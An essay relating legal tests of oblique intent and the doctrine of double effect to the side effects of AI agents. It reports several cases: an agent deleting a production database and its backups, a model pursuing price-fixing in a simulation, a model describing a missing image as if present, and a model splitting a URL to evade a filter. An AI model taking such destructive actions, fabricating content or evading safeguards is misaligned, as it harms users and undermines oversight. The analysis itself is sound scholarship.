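# Oblique intent, double effect and the side effects of AI systems

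## Intended harm, foreseen harm and trained systems

Criminal law and moral philosophy both distinguish harm that a person aims at from harm that a person only foresees, but they use the distinction differently. Under the law of *oblique intent*, a court may treat a side effect as intended if the defendant foresaw it as virtually certain. In moral philosophy, the *doctrine of double effect* may permit a harm as a proportionate side effect but forbid the same harm as an end or a means. Lawyers and philosophers developed these tests for people. Software agents now delete files and operate computers with little supervision, and their side effects raise the same problem.

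Suppose an operator tells a software agent to free space on a disk, and the agent destroys a customer's only backup. Three agents could have done this. Agent E (for "end") has the goal of destroying the backup, because of tampering or a fault in training, and uses the cleanup as an opportunity to do so. Agent M (for "means") deletes the backup to free space, because it is the largest file on the disk. Agent S (for "side effect") deletes a volume of old temporary files, and the storage provider's software erases any backup attached to a deleted volume. In this case the backup is on another machine, so its loss frees no space on the disk. The customer is equally badly off in all three cases.

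Agents E and M act in order to bring about the loss, which is *direct intent*. Agent S does not, but if it foresaw the loss as virtually certain, that is oblique intent.

Something close to Agent S's case happened on April 24, 2026. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the software company PocketOS's production database and backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explained that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent later generated text stating that it had guessed instead of verifying and had not understood how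 Railway's volumes behave. If that is accurate, the agent did not foresee the loss, but text generated afterwards is weak evidence of what went on inside the system before the deletion.

### The ladder of mental states

The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute drafted for US state legislatures, captures such differences by defining four mental states. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the drafters wanted these to replace words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning. Some states have enacted the definitions nearly unchanged; the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* is an example. The table applies the definitions to a human technician in the agent's place.

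| Mental state | Test for a harmful result | The technician who destroys the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Deletes it to hurt the customer, or to make room |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Deletes the temporary volume, knowing that the provider will erase the backup too |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Thinks there may be a backup attached, and deletes without checking |
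| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, but is not | Never thinks about backups, though any competent technician would |

The top row covers means as well as ends. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he still intended to corrupt a public official. Knowledge, in the next row down, corresponds roughly to oblique intent. English murder law, however, has no separate category for it. A jury may find intention itself if death was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it.

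The law also has a rule, called *wilful blindness*, for people who deliberately avoid finding out. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. A technician who strongly suspects that a backup is attached, and closes the settings page before it loads, may therefore legally count as knowing that it is attached. This technician differs from the merely reckless one only in degree.

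The same physical result can be a grave crime, a lesser one or no crime, depending on the defendant's mental state. A killing with direct intent is murder, while a reckless killing is normally manslaughter. Where an American statute does not specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. A few offences carry *absolute liability*, for which the prosecution need not prove any mental state. The usual justification for grading offences by mental state is that a person who chose a harm, or knowingly accepted it, deserves more blame than one who failed to notice it.

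Courts apply a *subjective* test to purpose and knowledge, based on what the defendant wanted or foresaw, and an *objective* test to negligence, based on what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Recklessness combines the two. The defendant must have been aware of the risk, but a court measures the decision to run it against the conduct of a law-abiding person.

The choice of test can decide a case. Two English boys, aged 11 and 12, lit some newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to burn itself out. It spread to the building and did about £1 million of damage. Under the test then in force, they were reckless if the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable person. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, abandoned that test and required that defendants themselves be aware of the risk. English law had already made a similar change to its test for intention.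 In 1960 the Lords held that a person intends the natural consequences of an act. Ashton recounts that the law soon abandoned this position because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

Subjective tests are hard to apply because nobody can directly observe what a defendant foresaw. Jurors infer it from what the person did and said, and the more obvious a result was, the less they will believe a denial. Ashton expected foresight to be easier to establish in algorithms, because an examiner with access can inspect any predictions they make, but he noted that some algorithms never explicitly predict the outcome of an action. Objective tests are also hard to apply to algorithms. Jurors know roughly what other adults know, but algorithms vary in design, and it is unclear what a "reasonable algorithm" would have foreseen.

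### Policies, weights and chains of thought

An AI system may or may not make a prediction that can be inspected, depending on how it works. A *policy* is the rule an AI system uses to turn what it observes into actions. Researchers often write it as π_θ(a | o), the probability of taking action *a* after observation *o*. Here θ stands for the *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A large model has billions of them.

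In reinforcement learning, reward sets the weights. The system acts, a scoring procedure assigns a number to the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions which earned high scores become more probable. In its simplest form the adjustment is

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | o),

where R is the reward and α a small step size. The gradient term ∇_θ gives the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The designers choose how to calculate R. They do not write the rule that results, and nothing in the formula requires the system to predict a consequence.

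Engineers could train the disk-cleaning agent on thousands of practice disks and reward it for each gigabyte freed. The weights would shift towards deleting large files that nobody has opened for months. Backups are large and rarely opened, so the trained policy would often delete them, although no engineer had written a rule about backups and the system had never produced a sentence about them. If the engineers added a penalty whenever a customer lost data, the weights might shift away from deleting files with certain names, dates or locations, because deleting these tended to bring the penalty. The policy would then act on a pattern in which deletions cause harm, although the system would still have produced no statement of that pattern.

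Language models make the question more confusing because they produce sentences. Developers train them to predict text and then usually train them further, partly with rewards. Many generate a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer or action and influences it. This text may not be a record of deliberation, though it reads like one.

The evidence only partly supports that reading. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a language model move through a small text maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction immediately. In the 753 decisions where the reasoning text contained an explicit commitment to a move, the forced choice had nearly always settled before that commitment appeared, by a median of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words).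 *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies the same issue with *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and detects decisions such as whether to use a tool. The visible reasoning may then justify a choice that the model has already encoded.

Even when a model decides early, the text it writes can still affect its action. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the forced action followed the transplanted text. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) reports that when models received a hint to the answer, the chain of thought made the hinted answer more probable even if it never mentioned the hint. A chain of thought can therefore help to cause an action while omitting something else that influenced it. In a test of foresight, a written prediction is useful evidence that the model foresaw an outcome, but the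 lack of one is only weak evidence that it did not.

### Stated, elicited and implicit foresight

*Stated foresight* is a prediction of a consequence that the system writes down before it acts. For example, the disk agent states its foresight if it writes in its log that deleting the volume will erase the backup, and then deletes the volume. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes a similar case. The testing company Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business against competitors, with a warning that only the most profitable would continue operating. The model described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it. This statement classifies an act rather than predicting a result, but the Code's definition of knowledge covers awareness of both. The simulated setting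 also matters, because the model recognized that its actions could not cause real-world harm.

*Elicited foresight* is a prediction that a system gives when asked, whether or not it made that prediction while acting. In three of the maze failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately about the same position, correctly answered that the wall blocked the direction it had chosen. These cases are illustrations, with no estimate of how common the pattern is, and the answers came from separate runs of the model. The answers show that the information was available to the model, but not that it played any part in the move. A subjective test concerns awareness at the time of the act, and a person may truthfully tell the police that a falling ladder would obviously break the window below without having thought of the window while climbing.

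*Implicit foresight* is information about a consequence that a system never stated but that an examiner can recover from its internal states or conduct. Anthropic gives an example from a test in which a placeholder had replaced an image. Mythos 5 described the missing image in detail without indicating a problem. A tool that translates internal activations into short descriptions repeatedly labelled the content as fabricated. If the tool was right, the model's activations contained the information that its user was about to receive a false description. Anthropic warns that the tool can itself invent things. Its output shows that the model associated the situation with fabrication, but not that the model reasoned about it or acted on it.

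Anthropic had reported similar findings about destructive actions in the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. When that model took transgressive actions, internal features that indicate some awareness of danger or rule-breaking were often active. These features made the behaviour less likely in some contexts and more likely in others. An internal signal that an action is wrong therefore does not guarantee restraint, and its legal or moral significance is unclear.

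### Intention, blame and liability

Even if an examiner could establish exactly what a system foresaw, they would still need to separate three questions: whether the system intended the harm, whether it is blameworthy, and whether a person or company is liable.

Intention concerns the part that the harm played in producing the action, but blame requires more. On the standard account of moral responsibility that Ashton sets out, the agent must have had alternatives, caused the outcome and been aware of the relevant facts. Some philosophers also require the agent to grasp the act's moral significance, which Ashton regards as problematic in an AI. A fox that breaks into a henhouse intends, in an ordinary sense, to kill the hens, but hardly anyone thinks it guilty.

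Liability is a separate question, because AI systems are not legal persons and cannot commit crimes. An owner who uses one to commit a crime is guilty, as with any other tool. Ashton points out that if the owner did not intend a crime, a prosecutor cannot rely on the law of abetting, because it requires someone else's crime and the system has committed none. Evidence that the system intended harm might still be relevant to what its owner knew or chose not to know. In other cases the system's intention does not matter. After the PocketOS deletion, the company's founder, Jer Crane, placed more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model. Railway's interface let a single call erase a volume and its backups without confirmation. A court could consider who should pay for the loss without deciding what the model had intended.

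Even if an agent can't be blamed, knowing its intentions helps predict what it will do. If the operator adds a bigger disk, Agents M and S no longer have a reason to delete anything, but Agent E still has as much reason as before. If the provider stops erasing backups along with their volumes, Agent S becomes harmless, but Agent M does not. Locking the backup doesn't affect Agent S's task, but Agent M will look for other files to delete or a way around the lock, and Agent E will keep trying to destroy the backup.

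Anthropic observed behaviour of this kind in Mythos 5. A test task needed figures from a public web address, but the instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter rejected the model's first request. The model then split the address into fragments to evade the filter. This workaround would be expected if reaching the page was a means to finishing the task, although one episode cannot settle the matter. Anthropic also replayed coding sessions from just before a destructive action and found that Mythos 5 was destructive more often than Claude Opus 4.8. That comparison helps in choosing between models, but it does not show whether a larger disk, a confirmation step or a retrained model would prevent further losses.

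Lawyers and philosophers developed their tests for intended and foreseen harm for people who deliberate. Do those tests apply to a trained system whose foresight may be encoded in its learned weights and never be expressed in words? If they do, what must someone know about the system before calling a harm intended, or merely foreseen?

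## R v Woollin: when foresight of near-certain death counts as intention

The leading English case on oblique intent is *R v Woollin*, which the House of Lords decided in 1998. Stephen Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, Karl, who hit a hard surface, fractured his skull and died. Prosecutors charged Woollin with murder, which in English law requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. They accepted that he had wanted neither, but argued that he had still intended serious injury.

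The trial judge first told the jury that they could not infer that Woollin intended serious harm unless it was a virtual certainty and Woollin had appreciated this. They should also ask whether he foresaw the harm "in the second before or at the time of throwing". The defence said that Woollin had not given the consequences a moment's thought. The next day the judge told the jury that they could find intention if Woollin must have realised that there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The jury convicted him of murder.

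A substantial risk may be far from a certainty. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend runs a substantial risk of a serious crash, but hardly anyone would say he intends to crash. The Court of Appeal nevertheless upheld the conviction, because it thought a judge had to mention virtual certainty only when the jury had no evidence of intent beyond the defendant's actions and their results.

The House of Lords disagreed. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, held that the words "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and therefore between murder and manslaughter. He also rejected a test that varied with the evidence, because a jury might disbelieve the additional evidence and a judge could not know this in advance. The Court of Appeal had suggested that the jury would have convicted on either wording, but Lord Steyn was not confident of that. Nobody had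 claimed that Woollin had ill-treated the child before, and the case for murder was not clear-cut. The Lords substituted a conviction for manslaughter.

### From Smith to Nedrick

By then the Lords had been trying to define the mental element of murder for almost four decades. In *DPP v Smith* (1960), a driver trying to avoid arrest killed a policeman who was clinging to his car. The Lords treated the driver as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen, whether or not he had. Parliament reversed this in the Criminal Justice Act 1967, and jurors have since had to decide what was in the particular defendant's mind.

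This left open how likely the defendant must have thought death was. In *Hyam* (1974), a woman burned down the house of her rival in love, killing the rival's children. Three of the five judges upheld her murder conviction, but each set a different threshold. One required her to have foreseen death or serious injury as highly probable, another as probable, and the third as a serious risk.

*Moloney* (1985) raised the threshold. A man had shot his stepfather during a contest to see who could load and fire a shotgun faster. Lord Bridge said that the probability a defendant foresaw had to be "little short of overwhelming" before it could establish intention. But the questions he drafted for juries did not mention probability. Jurors had to decide whether death or serious injury was a "natural consequence" of the act and whether the defendant foresaw it as one. A natural consequence can be unlikely,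 as infection is for most cuts.

The drafting caused trouble within a year. In *Hancock and Shankland* (1986), two striking miners pushed a concrete block off a bridge into the path of a taxi taking another miner to work, and killed the driver. They said they had meant only to block the road and frighten the passenger. A jury convicted them of murder after hearing the "natural consequence" questions, and the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. The Lords agreed that the questions were misleading, but Lord Scarman did not want judges to give juries any particular level of probability. A judge therefore had no good answer if the jury asked how probable the death had to be.

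In *Nedrick* (1986), a case with facts close to those of *Hyam*, a man poured paraffin through the front door of a house and lit it, and a child died. Lord Lane, in the Court of Appeal, wrote a model direction that set the required level of foresight at virtual certainty. Woollin's judge gave this direction on the first day and departed from it on the second. Lord Steyn noted that it had apparently caused no practical difficulties in twelve years, and the Lords approved it with one change of wording.

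### The wording of the direction

In murder trials, judges usually tell jurors to decide whether the defendant intended to kill or seriously injure, and leave the word "intended" unexplained. The *Nedrick* direction is for cases in which the defendant may not have wanted the result. According to a summary of *R v MD* (2004) by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, its purpose is to help the prosecution fill a gap in those rare cases. It has no bearing on direct intent. A sniper who fires at someone a mile away intends to kill, even if he expects to miss.

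When a judge does give the direction, jurors may not find intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from the defendant's actions, "barring some unforeseen intervention". This part of the test is objective, so a defendant who wrongly believed that a fall from a particular bridge was always fatal does not satisfy it if most people would have survived. Jurors must also be sure of a subjective element, that the defendant appreciated that death or serious injury was virtually certain.

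The threshold leaves some very dangerous conduct outside murder. Lord Steyn considered a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team. The terrorist may well have foreseen a risk to the team, but probably did not foresee that one of them was virtually certain to die. Lord Steyn accepted this result because the terrorist could be convicted of manslaughter, for which a judge can impose a life sentence. Lord Hope added that murder might still be possible in some such cases, depending on the class of people the bomber meant to kill.

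In a case that reached the Court of Appeal in 2008, a teenager had started a fire in his house while his family slept and walked away once it took hold. Jurors had to infer what he had appreciated about the danger. According to the LCCSA's summary of the appeal, the judges thought there was an overwhelming inference that he had appreciated that death or serious injury was virtually certain. They could infer this because almost every teenager knows what fire does to an occupied house.

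Many textbooks print the direction with the wrong verb. In Lord Lane's version, jurors were not entitled to "infer" intention unless they were sure of the virtual certainty and that the defendant appreciated it. Lord Steyn quoted that version in full and then replaced "infer" with "find", and Lord Hope agreed, so anyone who copies the quotation without reading on will reproduce the older word. The difference matters because "infer" suggests that intention is a further fact that jurors must deduce from foresight, while "find" does not commit them to that view.

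### Intention or evidence of intention

The change of verb did not settle whether foresight of a virtual certainty *is* intention or is only evidence of it. Let V stand for "the result was virtually certain", A for "the defendant appreciated this" and I for "the defendant intended the result". For a defendant who was not aiming at the result, the direction amounts to

I → (V and A).

If the jurors doubt V or A, they must not find intention. But Lord Steyn also described the effect of the direction by saying that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". That is the converse:

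(V and A) → I.

Under Lord Steyn's description, jurors must find intention if they are sure that the defendant's actions were virtually certain to cause death or serious harm and that the defendant realised this, but the wording he approved for use in court allows them not to find it.

Earlier authority supports both readings. In *Moloney*, Lord Bridge said that foresight of consequences belongs "not to the substantive law, but to the law of evidence", which the Court of Appeal quoted in *Nedrick*. But he also said that a man who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester intends to go there, even if he is only trying to escape from someone and would rather be anywhere else. In *Woollin: more on foresight and all that*, a critique of Lord Steyn's speech, the legal scholar C. G. Hall took the example to mean that foresight is ordinarily evidence of intention, but that a defendant intends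 a result he foresees as morally certain.

The Court of Appeal faced the question directly in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003). The victim, Jonathan Coles, had left a nightclub in Milton Keynes to look for a taxi, as Yule recounts in *R v Matthews and Alleyne (2003)*. The defendants threw him from a bridge into a river, although he had told them that he could not swim, and he drowned. The trial judge told the jury, in effect, that they must find intention if the defendants had appreciated that his death was virtually certain. The Court of Appeal held that this went too far, because the law had not yet defined intention in those terms. It still upheld the murder convictions, because the judges could not see how a jury could have failed to find intention once it was sure that the defendants had known he would die and had no intention of saving him.

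The Law Commission, the statutory body that reviews the law of England and Wales, likewise says in *Homicide law* (2025) that it is "open to the jury" to find intention in such a case, but that they do not have to. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of accomplices in *R v Jogee* (2016). Until then, courts could convict a robber of murder if he had foreseen that another member of his gang might kill someone. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) explains that since *Jogee* he must have intended the crime, and his foresight is only evidence from which a jury may infer that he did. However, *Jogee* concerned foresight of a possibility, so it does not decide what follows from foresight of a virtual certainty.

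On the evidence reading, foresight must be evidence of intention in some sense wider than aim or purpose, but no court has defined that sense. Judges give the direction when the defendant may not have been aiming at the result, and in *Woollin* the prosecution conceded that he was not. Foresight cannot prove an aim that everyone agrees was absent. Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth, both professors of criminal law, objected that the test does not specify when jurors may decline to find intention if they are sure that the defendant foresaw a virtually certain death. The Law Commission had acknowledged in 2006 that juries would have some discretion, and called it "the price of avoiding complexity".

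That discretion can be useful. Suppose a mother drops her child from an upstairs window to save him from a fire, knowing that the fall is virtually certain to break his legs, and he dies. The jury can acquit her of murder without a separate defence if foresight is only evidence of intention, but she needs one if foresight is intention, because she then intended serious injury. The Court of Appeal treated foresight of virtual certainty as intention in *Re A* (2000), about an operation to separate conjoined twins that would certainly kill one of them, so it had to find another ground for allowing the surgery.

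### Other ways to draw the line

The Law Commission has repeatedly tried to write a definition that avoids the dispute. In 1993 it proposed that a person acts intentionally with respect to a result if their purpose is to cause it, or if they know that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events" if they succeeded in causing some other result. Lord Steyn regarded similar words in an earlier draft code as very close to virtual certainty. The main difference is the condition about success, which matters when the plan may fail, as when a man bombs an aircraft for the insurance money knowing that his detonator is unreliable.

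In 2006 the Commission returned to the language of virtual certainty but dropped the objective part. Under that proposal, a jury could find intention if the defendant *thought* the result was virtually certain, whether or not it was. Tadros thought any definition of this kind would confuse jurors, because it stretches "intention" beyond its ordinary meaning. He preferred to define intention narrowly and list other states of mind that also suffice for murder.

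The *Model Penal Code* does roughly that. Section 2.02 separates knowledge from purpose, and the Code's definition of murder covers killings committed "purposely or knowingly". An American jury applying it can therefore convict someone who knew that the victim would die without calling that knowledge intention. Under this definition the purpose or knowledge must concern death, while an English defendant may be guilty of murder after intending only serious injury. But the Code also treats a reckless killing as murder if the circumstances show extreme indifference to human life. A prosecutor could have argued this against Woollin without proving that he foresaw anything as certain.

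German courts can also find intention without certainty. Under *dolus eventualis*, a person intends a death if they recognise it as a real possibility and accept it for the sake of their goal. Someone who recognises the same possibility but seriously trusts that it will not happen is only negligent. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice upheld the murder conviction of a man who had raced another driver through central Berlin, ignored red lights and killed a motorist. Unlike the English test, which is about how probable the defendant thought the death was, the German test also depends on his attitude to it.

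Exactly what the defendant foresaw may soon matter more in England. In 2026 the Law Commission provisionally proposed to divide murder into two degrees, the first for people who intend to kill and the second for those who intend serious injury. Only first-degree murder would carry a mandatory life sentence. If judges continued to use the *Woollin* direction, jurors would have to decide whether a defendant had foreseen that death was virtually certain or only that serious injury was. At present either is enough. The consultation closed on September 30, and the Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026) gives 2028 as the expected date of the final report.

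### Choosing not to know

A test based on knowledge gives people a reason to avoid learning the facts. In *Global-Tech Appliances v SEB* (2011), the leading American decision on wilful blindness, the French company SEB had patented a deep fryer whose outer surface stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him it had copied the design. He failed to find SEB's patent and reported that the fryer infringed none of those he had found. Pentalpha sold its fryers to American retailers, and SEB sued it for inducing them to infringe.

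The US Supreme Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. A lower court had thought it enough that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too weak, but still ruled against Pentalpha because it had been wilfully blind. The majority borrowed this doctrine from criminal law. It requires that the defendant subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. These two requirements are meant to separate wilful blindness from recklessness. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy.

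The *Model Penal Code*'s version of the rule, in section 2.02(7), does not require deliberate avoidance. Its exception for a person who "actually believes" that the fact does not exist protects people who are sincerely wrong. In *United States v Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. He said he had not known it was there. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, although the trial judge had not told the jury about the exception. Kennedy, then a judge on that court, dissented there too. He argued that without the exception, jurors might convict a man who really believed that the car contained no drugs, simply because his belief was foolish.

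The rule in section 2.02(7) covers only existing facts. For future results, the Code still requires awareness of practical certainty. Suppose the technician from the disk-space example is 80 per cent sure that a backup is attached to the volume, and knows that deleting the volume will erase any attached backup. He may count as knowing that the backup is attached. But he thinks there is a one in five chance that no backup will be lost, so he is not aware that the loss is practically certain. Whether he acted knowingly could depend on whether the offence is deleting a volume with a backup attached or causing the loss of a backup.

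Either version is difficult to apply to a software agent that deletes a volume without looking. If checks took time in training and earned no reward, the agent may have learned to omit them everywhere, including where it had no information suggesting a problem. That would be a failure to check. An examiner would need evidence that the agent represented the backup as probably present, and that this made it less likely to look, to call it wilful blindness.

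### How people use the word "intention"

English judges usually leave "intention" undefined, so it matters how people use the word. The philosopher Joshua Knobe tested this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story about a company chairman. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other version is the same, except that the programme helps the environment.

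Of those who read about harm, 82 per cent said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of the other group said that he had helped it intentionally. The chairman's goal, foresight and indifference were the same in both versions. Knobe found a similar difference with a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to take a hill, knowing that this will move them either into or out of the line of fire. Across the two experiments, participants gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

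The word "intentionally" in Knobe's question may exaggerate the effect. Hugh McCann (2005), in *Intentional Action and Intending*, found people less willing to say that the chairman *intended* the harm than that he caused it intentionally, and English jurors have to decide what a defendant intended. They also get far more evidence than a paragraph-long story provides, and time to discuss it. Knobe's result is still a problem for a direction under which jurors "may" find intention. If they use the ordinary concept, their disapproval of the defendant may influence a finding that is supposed to be about his state of mind. Legal training does not seem to remove the effect. Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde (2017), in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, gave side-effect stories to professional judges in France, who were more inclined to call a side effect intentional when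 it was worse.

People apply the same vocabulary to machines. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, found that participants ascribed an intention to deceive to a robot about as readily as to a human who made the same false statement. Michael Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people a story in which a human, a group or a robot knowingly ran a risk of serious harm. Participants attributed similar mental states to all three and judged their actions similarly wrong. To test whether people meant only that the robot "knew" in a manner of speaking, the researchers offered this as an answer, but most participants did not choose it. Participants blamed the robot less, however, when the harm happened than when it did not.

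These attributions depend partly on what people think the machine can do. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart told 347 participants about an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser, and varied the system's abilities. The more sophisticated the system seemed, the more willing participants were to say that it had known about the risk, and the more blame they shifted to it from its user. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues compared reactions to humans and machines across dozens of scenarios and concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by the outcome.

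So jurors would probably not find it absurd to be asked what a machine knew or intended. Their answers would be weaker evidence about the machine than they are about a person. Jurors have lifelong experience of inferring other people's thoughts from their conduct, but the participants in these studies had only the researchers' description of the system. When jurors apply the *Woollin* direction to a human defendant, they can normally assume that:

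- The person who foresaw the harm is also the person who acted. An AI product may combine a model that chooses the action, a second model that predicts its effects and a filter that scores the danger.
- The defendant had a purpose, and jurors can distinguish it from the side effects. Prosecutors conceded what Woollin did not want. Nobody can make that concession for a trained policy just by looking at its reward, because the policy may have learned to pursue something else.
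- Any foresight existed at the time of the act. The judge asked about the second before the throw. Elicited foresight does not answer that question.
- The defendant's confidence was definite enough to place on a scale, with "virtually certain" above "substantial risk". A language model may give one probability in answer to a question and a different one when the wording changes.
- The defendant knew roughly what the jurors know. A model that solves hard mathematical problems may still walk into a wall in a text maze.
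- What the defendant appreciated was available to him when he decided, so he could have stopped because of it. A system's implicit foresight may have no influence on its choice of action.

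## Two bomber pilots: the doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect treats aiming at a death as morally different from foreseeing it as virtually certain, a distinction that the *Woollin* direction lets jurors set aside. Philosophers usually explain the doctrine with a story about two pilots on the same side of a just war. The *terror bomber* bombs a school to kill the children inside and break the enemy's morale. The *strategic bomber* bombs a munitions factory to cut off the enemy's weapons. He knows the explosion will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside, and he has worried about this a great deal. The two raids kill the same number of children and weaken the enemy equally, and the pilots are equally sure of the results. Many people still think only the strategic bomber may go ahead.

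The version with the school comes from a 1987 book by the philosopher Michael Bratman, but British bombing policy had already moved from one kind of raid to the other during the Second World War. Di Nucci recounts in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect* that orders in June 1940 required crews to identify and aim at particular targets, and forbade indiscriminate bombing. By November, crews were told simply to aim at the centre of a city. Eventually they were to aim at built-up areas instead of dockyards or aircraft factories. Catholic writers were discussing these raids in terms of double effect before the war ended.

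### Aquinas and the four conditions

Thomas Aquinas usually gets the credit for the doctrine because of a passage on self-defence in his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*. Augustine had held that a private person may not kill even to save his own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that Aquinas disagreed because one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who kills an attacker may intend only to save himself, and the attacker's death is then "beside the intention". But his force must be in proportion to the threat, and he acts unlawfully if he uses more violence than he needs.

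This does not yet excuse the strategic bomber, because the man in Aquinas's example kills his attacker, while the schoolchildren threaten nobody. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas thought it wrong to cause the foreseeable death of an innocent person, whether or not the killer intended it. If that is right, Aquinas would have condemned both pilots.

Later Catholic writers turned the idea into a general test. In the version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949, a person may do something that will have both a good and a bad effect only if it meets four conditions:

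1. The action must be good in itself, or at least morally indifferent. Both pilots pass if the action is "dropping bombs on the enemy in a just war". The terror bomber fails if it is "bombing a school". Mangan's wording gives no rule for choosing between these descriptions.
2. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The strategic bomber intends to destroy the factory, so he passes. The terror bomber may take no pleasure in the deaths and may wish there were another way, but he fails because he drops the bombs in order to cause them.
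3. The bad effect must not be the means of producing the good one. The terror bomber fails again, because his plan works through the children's deaths. The strategic bomber passes, because losing the factory would hurt the enemy just as much if the school were empty.
4. There must be a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect. The raids cost the same number of lives and bring the same advantage, so on a simple count either both pilots pass or both fail.

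The conditions about intention and means overlap, but an act can meet one and fail the other. Suppose the strategic bomber also hates the people of the town and is glad of the chance to kill their children. The deaths are still not his means of weakening the enemy, but he now intends them for their own sake.

Defenders of the doctrine accept that an unintended harm can still be wrong. A doctor who treats kidney stone pain with a lethal dose of morphine cannot excuse himself by saying that he only foresaw the death. Most defenders also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must accept some extra risk to themselves to spare civilians. The strategic bomber might have to fly lower to improve his aim, or wait until the children have gone home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites rules of customary humanitarian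 law that require attackers to take all feasible precautions and, unless circumstances prevent it, to give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians. Philosophers rarely mention a warning when they tell the story, but a real pilot who drops his bombs without considering one may be acting wrongly even though he intends only to destroy the factory.

### What intending adds to foreseeing

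Neither pilot wants the children's deaths as an end in themselves, so the doctrine needs another difference between their states of mind. Many philosophers once thought that an intention was just a combination of desires and beliefs. That view makes the pilots hard to tell apart, because both want to win the war and believe that their bombs will kill the children. Bratman rejected it in *Two Faces of Intention*, arguing that people are planning creatures who often settle in advance on what they will do. In his 1987 book, he used the two pilots to show three ways an intention shapes a person's later thinking and conduct.

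Someone who intends a result has to work out how to bring it about. The terror bomber intends to kill the children, so he must find out when the school is full and whether his bombs will go through the roof. The strategic bomber has to work out how to destroy a factory, which he can do without thinking about how to kill a child.

An intention also rules out conflicting plans. Suppose each pilot could order a troop movement that would help elsewhere at the front but alarm the enemy into evacuating the school. The terror bomber would have to give up either the troop movement or his raid, while the strategic bomber could order the movement and still bomb the factory.

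An intention also guides what someone does when a plan fails. If the bombs miss the school, the terror bomber has a reason to turn round and try again, while the strategic bomber can fly home relieved as long as the factory is burning.

These differences concern what the pilots do and would do, as well as what they feel, so an observer could look for them. But the observer would see them only if the circumstances gave the pilots a reason to act differently. If the terror bomber's school also stands next to a factory and everything goes to plan, the two raids may look identical.

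The strategic bomber, however, weighed the children's deaths and chose a course of action that included them, so it may seem that he intends them too. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, presents this as a puzzle about decisions. In his example, a father who cannot both attend a job interview and collect his child from school decides to go to the interview, but treats leaving the child at school as something he merely predicts. Rozeboom thinks that the father has not fully settled what to do, because he has not accepted the main drawback. By this reasoning, the strategic bomber's decision must include the deaths, and if people intend everything they decide on, he intends to kill the children.

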